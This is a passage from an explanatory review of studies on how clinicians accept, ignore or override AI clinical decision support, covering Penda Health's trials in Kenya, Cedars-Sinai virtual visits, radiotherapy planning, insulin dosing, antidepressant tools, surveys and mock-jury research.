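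The record can miss the AI's influence in other ways. A clinician may take the AI's advice and warn a mother about fast breathing, but never type the warning into the record. Clinicians may also ask the AI more than once during a visit. The software produced 1,880 responses in the 1,469 visits, and the reviewers assessed only the first response in each.

Learning is harder still to detect. Suppose the AI corrects a clinician's dose of a children's allergy medicine in March, and she prescribes the right dose unprompted from then on. By August her initial notes are better and the AI has less to correct. Its influence, as measured from the log, would fall because she had learned from it. The log would look much the same if she had started ignoring the AI, except that her initial notes would not have improved. Anyone tracking acceptance over time therefore needs to track the quality of the initial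 notes as well.

Software could fill some of these gaps by prompting the clinician for her intended treatment before sending anything to the AI, saving a timestamped copy of each version of the notes, and recording which parts of the response appeared on the screen. These steps would take a busy clinician a few seconds per patient, but the records would still not show what she would have done after a second look at the case without the AI's advice.

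### Why clinicians passed over the advice

Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, examined the logs of 258,106 Penda visits between February and October 2024 and gathered the views of 42 staff. Clinicians used the AI in 21.7% of the visits, so in most visits they had no AI advice to accept or refuse. Use rose from 4% to 47% over the period.

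Clinicians often skipped the AI because the case looked familiar. Some used it only for complex or unclear cases, and others used it occasionally to confirm a decision. Selective use saves time, but it leaves out patients whose clinicians are confident and wrong. The audit covered only visits in which a clinician used the AI, so it omits any corrections that clinicians missed by skipping it. Obong’o and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider software that provides suggestions without a request from the clinician.

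When clinicians did ask for advice, it did not always suit a Kenyan clinic. Staff reported that the AI suggested medicines not sold in Kenya and tests that clinics like theirs rarely do. Some advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes drugs differed from national protocols. The AI also mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. The audit found similar errors, such as the AI flagging an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Slow internet also frustrated staff.

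Staff used the AI far more at the end of the period than at the start, and said that their confidence in it grew with training and experience. The reviewers found a problem with cultural fit or local resources in only 7 of 1,469 responses. These findings fit poorly with Agweyu and colleagues' argument that ill-fitting advice made clinicians trust the AI less, so that they later ignored good advice too, though this may be true of some individuals.

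The length of the responses may matter more. Early users complained that the answers were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a version of no more than one paragraph, which clinicians chose in 61% of interactions. The audit covered only the "comprehensive" version, which ran to several paragraphs and accounted for 15% of interactions. Clinicians who receive several paragraphs between patients are likely to skip some of them, so the 362 missed corrections may overstate how often clinicians missed corrections in the shorter answers. But clinicians who chose the long version may have been unusually keen to learn from it, and one reported using it for learning and for complex cases.

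The interviewers didn't ask clinicians about particular suggestions they had ignored, so the interviews reveal common complaints about the AI but can't show which complaint explains which refusal. Some of the 362 refusals may have had a good reason that was missing from the notes, such as a mother being unable to afford the test.

User ratings could not replace this information. Clinicians rated 31% of the AI's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. Yet the audit, which covered part of the same period, found no AI-related change in most notes. A clinician may give a thumbs-up because the answer agrees with her, or because it taught her something she didn't need for that patient.

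### When only the signed decision survives

Zeltzer and colleagues compared the AI's suggestions with physicians' final decisions in *Comparison of initial artificial intelligence (AI) and final physician recommendations*, the study of 461 virtual visits mentioned earlier, because they had no drafts of the physicians' plans. The patients used an urgent care service run by the Cedars-Sinai hospital group. Before each video call, an AI chat asked the patient roughly 25 questions, read the medical record and proposed a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals.

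The AI and the physician agreed in 57% of visits, under a strict test that counted a different dose or one extra laboratory test as a disagreement. Physician reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They judged 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful.

Physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and the researchers don't know how often physicians did so. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, called this the study's "major uncertainty", according to ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai study finds AI tool could improve care in virtual urgent care*.

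How a hospital should respond to these results depends on whether physicians saw the AI's suggestions. If physicians never scrolled down to them, the study compared the AI with physicians working alone, and a more visible display might improve care. If they read the suggestions and rejected them, making them more visible might achieve little. Zeltzer and colleagues call their findings a conservative estimate of the AI's potential to improve care, which makes sense mainly if many physicians never saw the advice.

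The most serious errors are just as ambiguous. In the weighted sample, about 13 of the AI's recommendations were potentially harmful, and in about 8 of those visits the physician's decision was potentially harmful too. The physician may have followed the AI, or both may have missed the same warning sign. Physicians made roughly 21 potentially harmful decisions, and in about 12 of those visits the AI's recommendation was optimal. The AI could have helped most in those 12 visits, provided that the physician looked at the recommendation and accepted it.

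Nearly two-thirds of the AI's net lead came from visits for urinary symptoms, which made up about a fifth of the sample. Reviewers rated the AI better in 40.8% of these visits and the physician better in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%. As one example of a physician's mistake, the reviewers cited a failure to order a urine culture for a patient with repeated infections. A reminder to order the test might provide a good part of the AI's benefit for urinary symptoms without a full AI plan.

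The reviewers' comments also give a rough idea of how much the video call contributed. The comments covered 111 visits in which one plan scored better and at least one was inadequate or potentially harmful. In about 12 of these visits, less than 3% of the full sample, the physician did better because the patient's story had changed since the chat or because the physician could see something, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. The share would probably be higher among people with several illnesses, because a short questionnaire leaves out more about them.

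The comparison favours the AI in some ways. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from it, and K Health, the company that makes the AI, funded the study and supplied staff who helped review the cases. The study also left out 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, in which the AI's confidence was too low for it to offer its usual recommendations. The results therefore apply to an AI that can leave low-confidence cases to the physician.

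### Choosing a plan that a patient will receive

Radiotherapy provides a direct comparison between simulated and real decisions. A radiotherapy plan sets the direction, shape and strength of the beams so that the tumour receives a high dose and nearby organs a low one. A specialist usually prepares the plan and an oncologist approves it. Chris McIntosh and colleagues at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto used the plans of 99 earlier patients to train software to plan radiotherapy for prostate cancer.

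They then tested it on 100 new cases, as described in UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021). For each case, the oncologist chose between a machine-made plan and a human-made one without knowing which was which. Half of the patients had already been treated, so the choice had no consequences. The other half were about to start treatment and would receive the chosen plan.

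Ridley's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?* gives the results for each group. UroToday's *ASTRO 2022* (2022), which reports on a talk by one of the researchers, adds how often oncologists chose the machine's plan when it was better.

| | Patient already treated | Patient about to start |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist found the machine's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Oncologist chose the machine's plan | 83% | 61% |
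| Oncologist chose it when it was the better plan | 92% | 71% |

The machine's plans were better in about 80% of cases in both groups, yet the share of these better plans that oncologists turned down rose from 8% to 29%. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*, a review, also reports this 21-point fall in acceptance and says the plans involved were better on both expert review and measurement.

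The same figures give a rough estimate of how often oncologists chose the machine's plan when it was not the better one. If the machine's plan was better in exactly 80% of cases, they chose it in about 47% of the other cases in the simulation and 21% in real treatment. On this estimate, real stakes made them more reluctant to choose the machine's plans, good or bad, but no worse at telling which plan was better (d′ stayed at roughly 1.4).

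The oncologists did not know which plan came from the machine, so open distrust of AI can't easily explain the change, but familiarity might. In *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), Tom Purdie, the study's senior author, said that when two plans were of similar quality, physicians seemed to return to those that looked like plans they had used before. An oncologist about to treat a patient may reasonably prefer a type of plan whose side effects she has seen.

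Chance and differences between the groups could also have contributed to the fall. The researchers did not randomise patients to the two phases, which involved seven and nine oncologists. Each phase included 50 patients, so by a rough calculation the true fall could be anywhere between 5 and 39 percentage points.

The reluctance seems to have faded, whatever its cause. In more than 100 later patients, oncologists at the hospital chose a machine-made plan about 80% of the time, according to UroToday. The hospital had spent over two years introducing the software and consulting its staff. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from a company that sells radiotherapy planning software, so they have a financial interest in its adoption.

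A later study at the same hospital found no sign that oncologists were reluctant to choose machine-made plans. Tsang, Tsui and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning*, gave oncologists two or three unlabelled plans for each of 61 patients with brain tumours who were about to start treatment. Machine-made plans were 34.5% of those offered and 36.1% of those chosen. The oncologists correctly identified the machine's plan about half the time, only slightly better than guessing. However, the study had no simulated phase, so it can't show whether they would have chosen the machine's plans more often if their choices had not affected patients' treatment.

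In a *Parallel/Opposed* debate (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026), two medical physicists disagree about how common the fall in preference is. Joseph Harms says several studies found a drop of a few percentage points between testing and clinical use. Carlos Cardenas points to a head and neck cancer study in which clinicians chose the automated plan for 29 of 30 patients. That result makes it unlikely that clinicians always turn away from automated plans when treating real patients.

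Cardenas and Harms also disagree about what an edit means. In a study of breast cancer, the specialists who prepare radiotherapy plans adjusted 35% of the AI-made plans that already met every goal. Cardenas thinks routine changes like these cause rework and inconsistency and may not improve care. Harms thinks experienced planners notice things the numerical goals leave out. An edit log would look the same in either case, so to find out who is right, reviewers would have to compare each plan before and after the edit without knowing which version came first.

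## Trials that follow patients

Reviewers can judge from the notes whether a plan improved, but the quality of a plan doesn't fully determine whether the patient recovers. To learn whether AI suggestions improve health, researchers have to follow the patients. A trial at Penda Health followed them for two weeks after each visit. It used a newer version of the tool, because clinicians had to ask the earlier version for advice and often skipped it.

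### Green, yellow and red

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version of AI Consult that runs in the background. When a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or medicines, and clicks elsewhere, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible safety problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing but can do so without changing the plan.

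OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The AI flagged that the diagnosis did not account for the anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency to the record.

Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable changing it, so Penda moved the check earlier. It also had to stop some needless alerts, such as those for missing blood pressure readings in children, since its clinics don't routinely measure children's blood pressure.

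### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians with and without the new tool, which Penda had randomly given to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits between late January and mid-April 2025, but the true total is probably 39,579. It lists 20,589 visits in the AI group, while its total adds up only with 20,859, the figure in OpenAI's post. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

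From March onwards, treatment errors were 12.7% less common with the tool (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%). The paper's figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

In the first month, the reduction was only 4.3% and could easily have been due to chance. The software generated alerts for the comparison group but hid them, so the researchers could compare the share of visits in each group that ended with an unresolved red alert. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, which suggests that clinicians who could see the alerts often did nothing about them. Penda then made the software faster, arranged for respected clinicians to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near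 40% among the rest.

The 12.7% is therefore the combined effect of the software and a management campaign. A hospital that only installs the software might see results closer to those of the first month, although clinicians may also have improved as they got used to the software.

Unresolved red alerts are a useful but imperfect target. Raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits in which the last treatment alert was red, 54% in which it was yellow and 34% in which it was green. The colours were therefore informative, but a green alert did not guarantee a sound plan. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of clinicians left no red alerts unresolved. That would be ideal only if every red alert were right. If some are wrong, clinicians who want a good ranking have a reason to follow those too.

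Clinicians with the tool also seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. The same happened for treatment alerts alone. Because the first treatment alert comes before the AI has commented on the treatment, clinicians were probably writing better plans unprompted. They may also have learned what to type to avoid a pop-up.

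The raters could not tell these explanations apart, because they saw only the notes and not the patients. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Raters expected a treatment plan to include follow-up and advice to the patient, which clinicians may give without writing down. Some of the reduction in treatment errors may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Language models that rated the same notes found a larger reduction (19% to 22%) than the physicians did, but Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a model may favour notes that another model helped improve.

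Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only slightly more often than chance about whether it contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). Random disagreement usually hides a real difference and rarely creates a false one, so it casts more doubt on the exact size of the effect than on its existence. The results also call for caution because OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

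Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 40% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Hiding alerts from clinicians in the comparison group raised an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after a visit in which the software generated several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. An infant with low oxygen also died in the AI group, where alerts were meant to be visible, even though the software had recommended giving oxygen. Penda doesn't know whether the clinician saw the alerts, which did not yet appear reliably.

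### A randomised trial with 9,691 patients

Four days after that study ended, a trial designed to test patient outcomes began in all 16 Penda clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and reported the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in the trial.

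Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Physicians then decided whether each patient's treatment had failed, without knowing whether the patient's clinician had used AI. A failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death.

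Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure with AI, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, but neither result is clear evidence of an effect.

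Raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. Suppose that an AI prevents a quarter of treatment failures in each of two clinics:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) |
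| Both clinics together | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The AI helps in both clinics, but the totals make it look harmful because most patients in the AI group attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem.

The Kenyan groups were just as uneven. The clinic in Zimmerman, a Nairobi neighbourhood, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the one in Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often in Zimmerman than in Pipeline, the raw comparison would be biased against the AI. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the paper does not break down the failures by clinic and group. A few busy clinicians with many failures could have had a similar effect, because they count for more in a raw total than in an analysis that adjusts for differences between clinicians.

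The adjusted result is the better estimate because it compares patients in similar circumstances. It corresponds to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but these were not independent results, because the statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

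The paper's abstract calls the AI safe, but the trial can't rule out a substantial increase in rare harms, as the paper acknowledges. Reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the AI, and 14 patients in the AI group were hospitalised or died, compared with 17 in the control group. However, the odds ratio for these events could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.94.

### Better-rated plans, similar prescriptions

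A panel of Kenyan family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 of the visits. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). For example, if the panel approved of 60% of plans without AI, it would approve of about 72% with AI.

Measures of particular treatment decisions showed no such improvement. Clinicians made the right decision about antibiotics for 42% of patients with a fever when they used AI and 46% when they did not. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment when the clinician used AI and 24% when the clinician did not. Both comparisons involved only about 300 patients, so the differences could be due to chance, and the AI could still have helped. But these measures depend less on how fully the clinician writes up the visit, so the AI may have improved the explanations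 and follow-up instructions in the notes more than the choice of drugs.

There was one small sign that prescribing changed. After adjustment, antibiotics cost $0.15 less per patient in the AI group, while running the model cost about $0.04. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, but they had not planned this comparison.

### How clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts

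The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the AI group. They rated each suggestion, recorded whether the clinician had followed it, and judged whether her response was justified. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* includes a flow diagram with the following counts:

| Panel's rating of the suggestion | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
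| Safe or mostly safe (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| All (1,000) | 195 | 573 | 232 |

The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Clinicians had followed the suggestion partly in 487 of these, not at all in 214, and fully in only 15. The panel's main complaint was therefore that clinicians relied too little on the suggestions.

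The clinicians showed some ability to tell good suggestions from bad. They followed 78% of the safe suggestions at least partly, compared with 60% of the unsafe ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. That is much better than in the earlier audit of Penda's first tool, where clinicians appeared to prefer harmful advice. But the clinicians here were about equally likely to follow safe and unsafe suggestions in full (20% and 21%), and 42 unsafe suggestions are too few for a precise estimate.

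The figure of 716 is weaker evidence about the clinicians' judgement than it seems. The panel approved of 180 responses in which clinicians fully followed the suggestion, and clinicians fully followed exactly 180 safe suggestions. It approved of 18 refusals, and clinicians refused 17 unsafe suggestions. The panel seems to have judged nearly every refusal by whether the suggestion was unsafe. A clinician who refused a safe suggestion for a good but unrecorded reason would therefore have received no credit.

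Partial following is even harder to interpret, because a clinician who changes a dangerous drug but skips a recommended test counts the same as one who orders the test but keeps the drug. The panel approved of 86 partial responses, at least 45 of them to safe suggestions, so it accepted that clinicians sometimes have good reason to take only some of the advice.

### Why better plans may not change outcomes

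Penda's raters found treatment errors in more than half of visits without AI, but treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the trial. If the error rate was similar in the trial, more than nine in ten patients with a flawed plan avoided treatment failure. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. So even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

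Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. If the AI prompts a clinician to treat high blood pressure, the patient may avoid a stroke ten years later. Other patients never buy the medicine or stop taking it early.

A better treatment plan can make the measured outcome worse. In the earlier Penda study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that some patients judge a visit by whether they get the medicine they expected. In the randomised trial, a return visit with unresolved symptoms could count as a treatment failure. If a mother leaves without amoxicillin for her child's viral cough and comes back on day five, the trial might record a failure even though the plan was right.

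The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% without AI to 1%. They report that failures were rarer than expected, but the rate without AI was 2%, as their sample-size calculation had assumed.

A standard formula gives the number of patients that a trial needs:

patients needed = 2 × D × 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

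Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with AI. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. D is the design effect, which accounts for patients of the same clinician tending to have similar results. The researchers assumed that D was 1.5.

| Change to detect | Patients needed, before dropouts |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1% | 7,000 |
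| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.5% | 32,000 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2% to 1.75% | 139,000 |
| Hospitalisation or death falls from 0.4% to 0.3% | 164,000 |

Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of that difference. If the AI really prevented a quarter of treatment failures, a trial of this size had about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant result.

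Treatment errors fell by about 13% in the earlier Penda study, which suggests that even a quarter was optimistic. If every treatment failure came from such an error, and the AI prevented serious and trivial errors in equal proportion, failures would also fall by about 13%, from 2% to roughly 1.75%. A trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect that change. The AI could do better if red alerts mainly prevented serious errors, but even in visits with a red treatment alert, treatment errors fell by only 18%.

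Two independent academics calculated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospitalisations and deaths, and the researchers decided not to extend their own trial. Penda's clinics receive about 400,000 visits a year, so a trial of that size is conceivable there, but phoning every patient twice would be expensive.

Researchers could instead choose an outcome that changes more readily, but it may be a poor measure of health. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomised 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Some talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, and the chatbot sent the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Their consultations were 29% shorter, lasting about three minutes instead of four and a half. The trial did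 not measure whether patients recovered faster.

The specialists' notes, including their treatment plans, did not differ detectably between the groups. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's suggestions, but it is weaker than that because, when the specialist had recorded something to compare, the report rarely conflicted with it. A specialist who copies a suggestion she would have reached anyway leaves the same note as one who ignores it.

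### Insulin doses, where the result shows within days

Blood glucose responds to insulin within hours, so every patient provides useful information about the dose. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) needed only 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai. Software suggested each day's insulin doses for half of them, and physicians reviewed the suggestions on their morning rounds. Three senior diabetes specialists chose the doses for the other half. Skin sensors recorded glucose for five days, but the physicians did not use those readings to set doses.

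Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time within the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% in the specialists' group, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had set out to test whether the AI was at most 6 points worse, and the result was well within that limit. It doesn't show that the AI was better, because the confidence interval includes zero.

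Physicians adopted 752 of the 760 suggestions, an override rate of 1.1%, so the AI group was treated almost as if the software had set the doses alone. The trial provides good evidence about the software's doses but almost none about whether the physicians' review improved them. The eight overrides could matter a great deal if each prevented a dangerous drop in glucose, or not at all if the suggested doses were fine.

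The physicians were probably right to accept most of the suggestions, since their patients did about as well as those whose doses came from specialists. In another setting, so few overrides might suggest automation bias. These physicians also had an easier task than the Kenyan clinicians, because endocrinologists had already chosen the type of insulin treatment and the software only adjusted the dose. The trial also excluded patients with severe kidney or heart disease, serious infections or planned surgery, for whom a physician might have had more reason to overrule the software.

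Other trials of AI and insulin may not involve a clinician's decision. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* covers systems ranging from dose suggestions to closed-loop devices, which adjust insulin automatically. A good result for an automatic device shows that its doses work, but it doesn't show that a clinician would accept them.

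### Antidepressants, where the first choice often fails

Many patients with depression don't improve on the first drug they try, so a better choice could produce a visible benefit within weeks. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) tested software that estimates a patient's chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations. The software also ranks these options, tracks symptoms and guides clinicians through a treatment guideline. Clinicians using it could prescribe whatever they liked. Clinicians in the control group received the guideline, training in its use and their patients' questionnaire results, but not the software.

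After up to 12 weeks, 12 of 42 patients (28.6%) in the software group and none of 19 in the control group were in remission (p = 0.01). At face value, this effect is far larger than any in the Kenyan trial, but it rests on very few patients. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of the control group, or two patients, to reach remission. If two had, the difference would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.19).

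The patient groups may also have differed from the start. Clinicians with the software enrolled 53 patients and those without it enrolled 21, although the researchers had randomised similar numbers of clinicians to each group. Clinicians who were keen on the software may have recruited different patients or tried harder with them. The trial stopped early because it ran out of money, and many of the researchers worked for the software's developer or held shares in it.

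The published results don't include an override rate, so they don't show how often clinicians prescribed the top-ranked drug. Two-thirds of clinicians opened the rankings at the first treatment visit, 7% at the second, and almost none after that. The drop was partly by design, because the AI could help only with the initial choice and could not adapt when a drug failed. It also tended to rank the same drug, escitalopram, first. Clinicians used the guideline module much more consistently, and about half still opened it at the last visit. If the benefit is real, it may have come more from regular reminders to adjust treatment than from the AI's predictions.

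A later trial of a different tool gives firmer evidence that help with choosing an antidepressant can benefit patients. Andrea Cipriani and colleagues published the trial in *JAMA* in March 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool*. The tool, PETRUSHKA, combines data on the drugs with the patient's preferences. HMP Global Learning Network's *Decision Tool Reduces Antidepressant Dropout in Major Depressive Disorder* reports that 17% of patients stopped treatment within eight weeks when their clinicians used PETRUSHKA, compared with 27% under usual care. Symptoms of depression and anxiety had also improved more in the PETRUSHKA group after 24 weeks.

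Many patients stop taking an antidepressant early, so a difference in early stopping is much easier to detect than one in a rare outcome. A trial that randomises patients individually needs only about 530 in total for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in early stopping from 27% to 17%.

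## What pushes clinicians to accept or refuse: surveys, mock juries and rules

A clinician who disagrees with an AI may consider more than which plan is better. She may worry that colleagues will think less of her for using the software, that her patient will question why she overruled it, or that a jury will do the same if the patient is harmed. Nearly all the evidence on these pressures comes from surveys and hypothetical cases, which record what people say they would do or think. This can differ considerably from what clinicians do at work.

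### What clinicians say they would do

Andrew Hantel of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and colleagues asked 204 US oncologists what they would do if an approved AI recommended a different regimen from the one they had planned. The most common answer, from 36.8%, was to present both options and let the patient decide (OncLive). Oncologists at academic centres gave this answer more often than others (Medical Xpress, 2024). The survey ran from November 2022 to July 2023 (Becker's Hospital Review), when few oncologists had used a language model at work, so opinions may have changed since.

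Offering both plans makes sense when both are acceptable and the choice depends on what the patient values. It works less well when one plan is wrong. Suppose the AI's regimen is right for 60 of 100 such patients and the oncologist's for the other 40. If half the patients in each group choose the AI's regimen, 30 get the right treatment because of the AI's advice, 20 get the wrong one because of it, and 50 are treated correctly overall. That is more than the 40 the oncologist alone would have treated correctly, but fewer than the AI's 60. To do better than chance, patients need help judging which plan suits them, and most of that help has to come from the oncologist. In the same survey, 84.8% said that oncologists must be able to explain such a model before clinics use it, but only 23.0% said that patients must be able to.

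Radiologists in a 2026 survey reported being much less open to AI advice. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 33 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and 2 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The AI may still correct radiologists more often than these answers suggest, because an alert can prompt a radiologist who distrusts it to look at the scan again. Clinicians in Cabitza and colleagues' experiments accepted roughly a third of the right advice that contradicted them. The radiologists' distrust may also be sensible, because only 12 of the 65 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

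### What colleagues and patients think

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, tested whether using AI damages a physician's reputation. They showed each of 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins one of three versions of a case in which a physician recommends a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The drug was the same in every version.

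| How the physician used AI | Clinical skill (out of 7) | Competence (out of 7) | Patient's experience of care (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify her decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main decision-making tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

The skill score averages ratings of the physician's management skills and of how appropriate the new drug was. The two ratings were closely correlated (0.86), so clinicians probably thought less of the same prescription when an AI was involved. Yet on average they rated the technology moderately useful for making assessments accurate (4.30 out of 7).

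Using AI only to verify a decision recovered a little over half of the lost skill rating. This gives physicians a reason to write their own plan first, but the case didn't cover what happens when the check finds a mistake. A physician who then changes her plan might look careful, or she might look as if the AI decided for her. If colleagues think the AI decided, concern for her reputation would discourage the corrections that checking is meant to produce. It would also give her a reason to consult a chatbot privately, leaving the hospital with no record of the suggestion.

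Volunteers from one health system's mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians were rating an imaginary colleague. Nobody measured whether physicians lose referrals or avoid AI as a result. The survey dates from August and September 2024, and the stigma may fade as more clinicians use these tools.

The public also rates physicians lower for using AI, though apparently less severely. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults gave a physician an average competence rating of 3.85 when the description did not mention AI and 3.58 when it said she used AI for treatment. Their willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.15.

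Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disagrees*, examined how patients react when they learn that an AI disagrees with their doctor. In the study, 135 US adults discussed everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy. A second AI then agreed or disagreed. Tutella (2026), in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, reports that agreement made the doctor's recommendation more credible, while disagreement made participants feel that the medicine was less certain and the doctor lazier. These effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. With a doctor they knew, people might react less strongly, or they might feel more let down.

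Chen suggests that doctors can raise a disagreement indirectly, for example by saying that one of their tools has highlighted a few points worth exploring. This may protect the patient's confidence, but it fits poorly with the view, held by 81.4% of the oncologists, that patients should consent to the use of AI in treatment decisions. A patient who hears only about "a tool" may not realise that she is choosing between a plan from her doctor and one from an AI. The researchers also recommend explaining why the AI might be wrong for this patient, which avoids the problem.

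Patients may also be less willing to follow a clinician who recommends doing less than the AI advises, but not one who recommends doing more. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine the results of a lung cancer scan. When the AI advised an immediate further scan and the radiologist advised waiting six months, 47.9% chose to follow the radiologist, compared with 63.0% when there was no AI. When the radiologist advised the immediate scan and the AI advised waiting, 64.5% followed the radiologist.

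If treatment works the same way, the mother may be upset if a clinician ignores an AI's advice to prescribe amoxicillin for her coughing child, but not if the clinician ignores advice to withhold it. That would push clinicians towards accepting suggestions to add care, whether or not the suggestions are right.

### What mock juries decide

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) describes research into how AI affects malpractice verdicts. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues had published the main study in *NEJM AI* the year before. They gave more than 1,300 members of the public two fictional lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. Participants saw one of five versions. One version involved no AI. In the other four, the AI either also missed the abnormality or found it, and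 participants either were or were not told how often the AI makes mistakes.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

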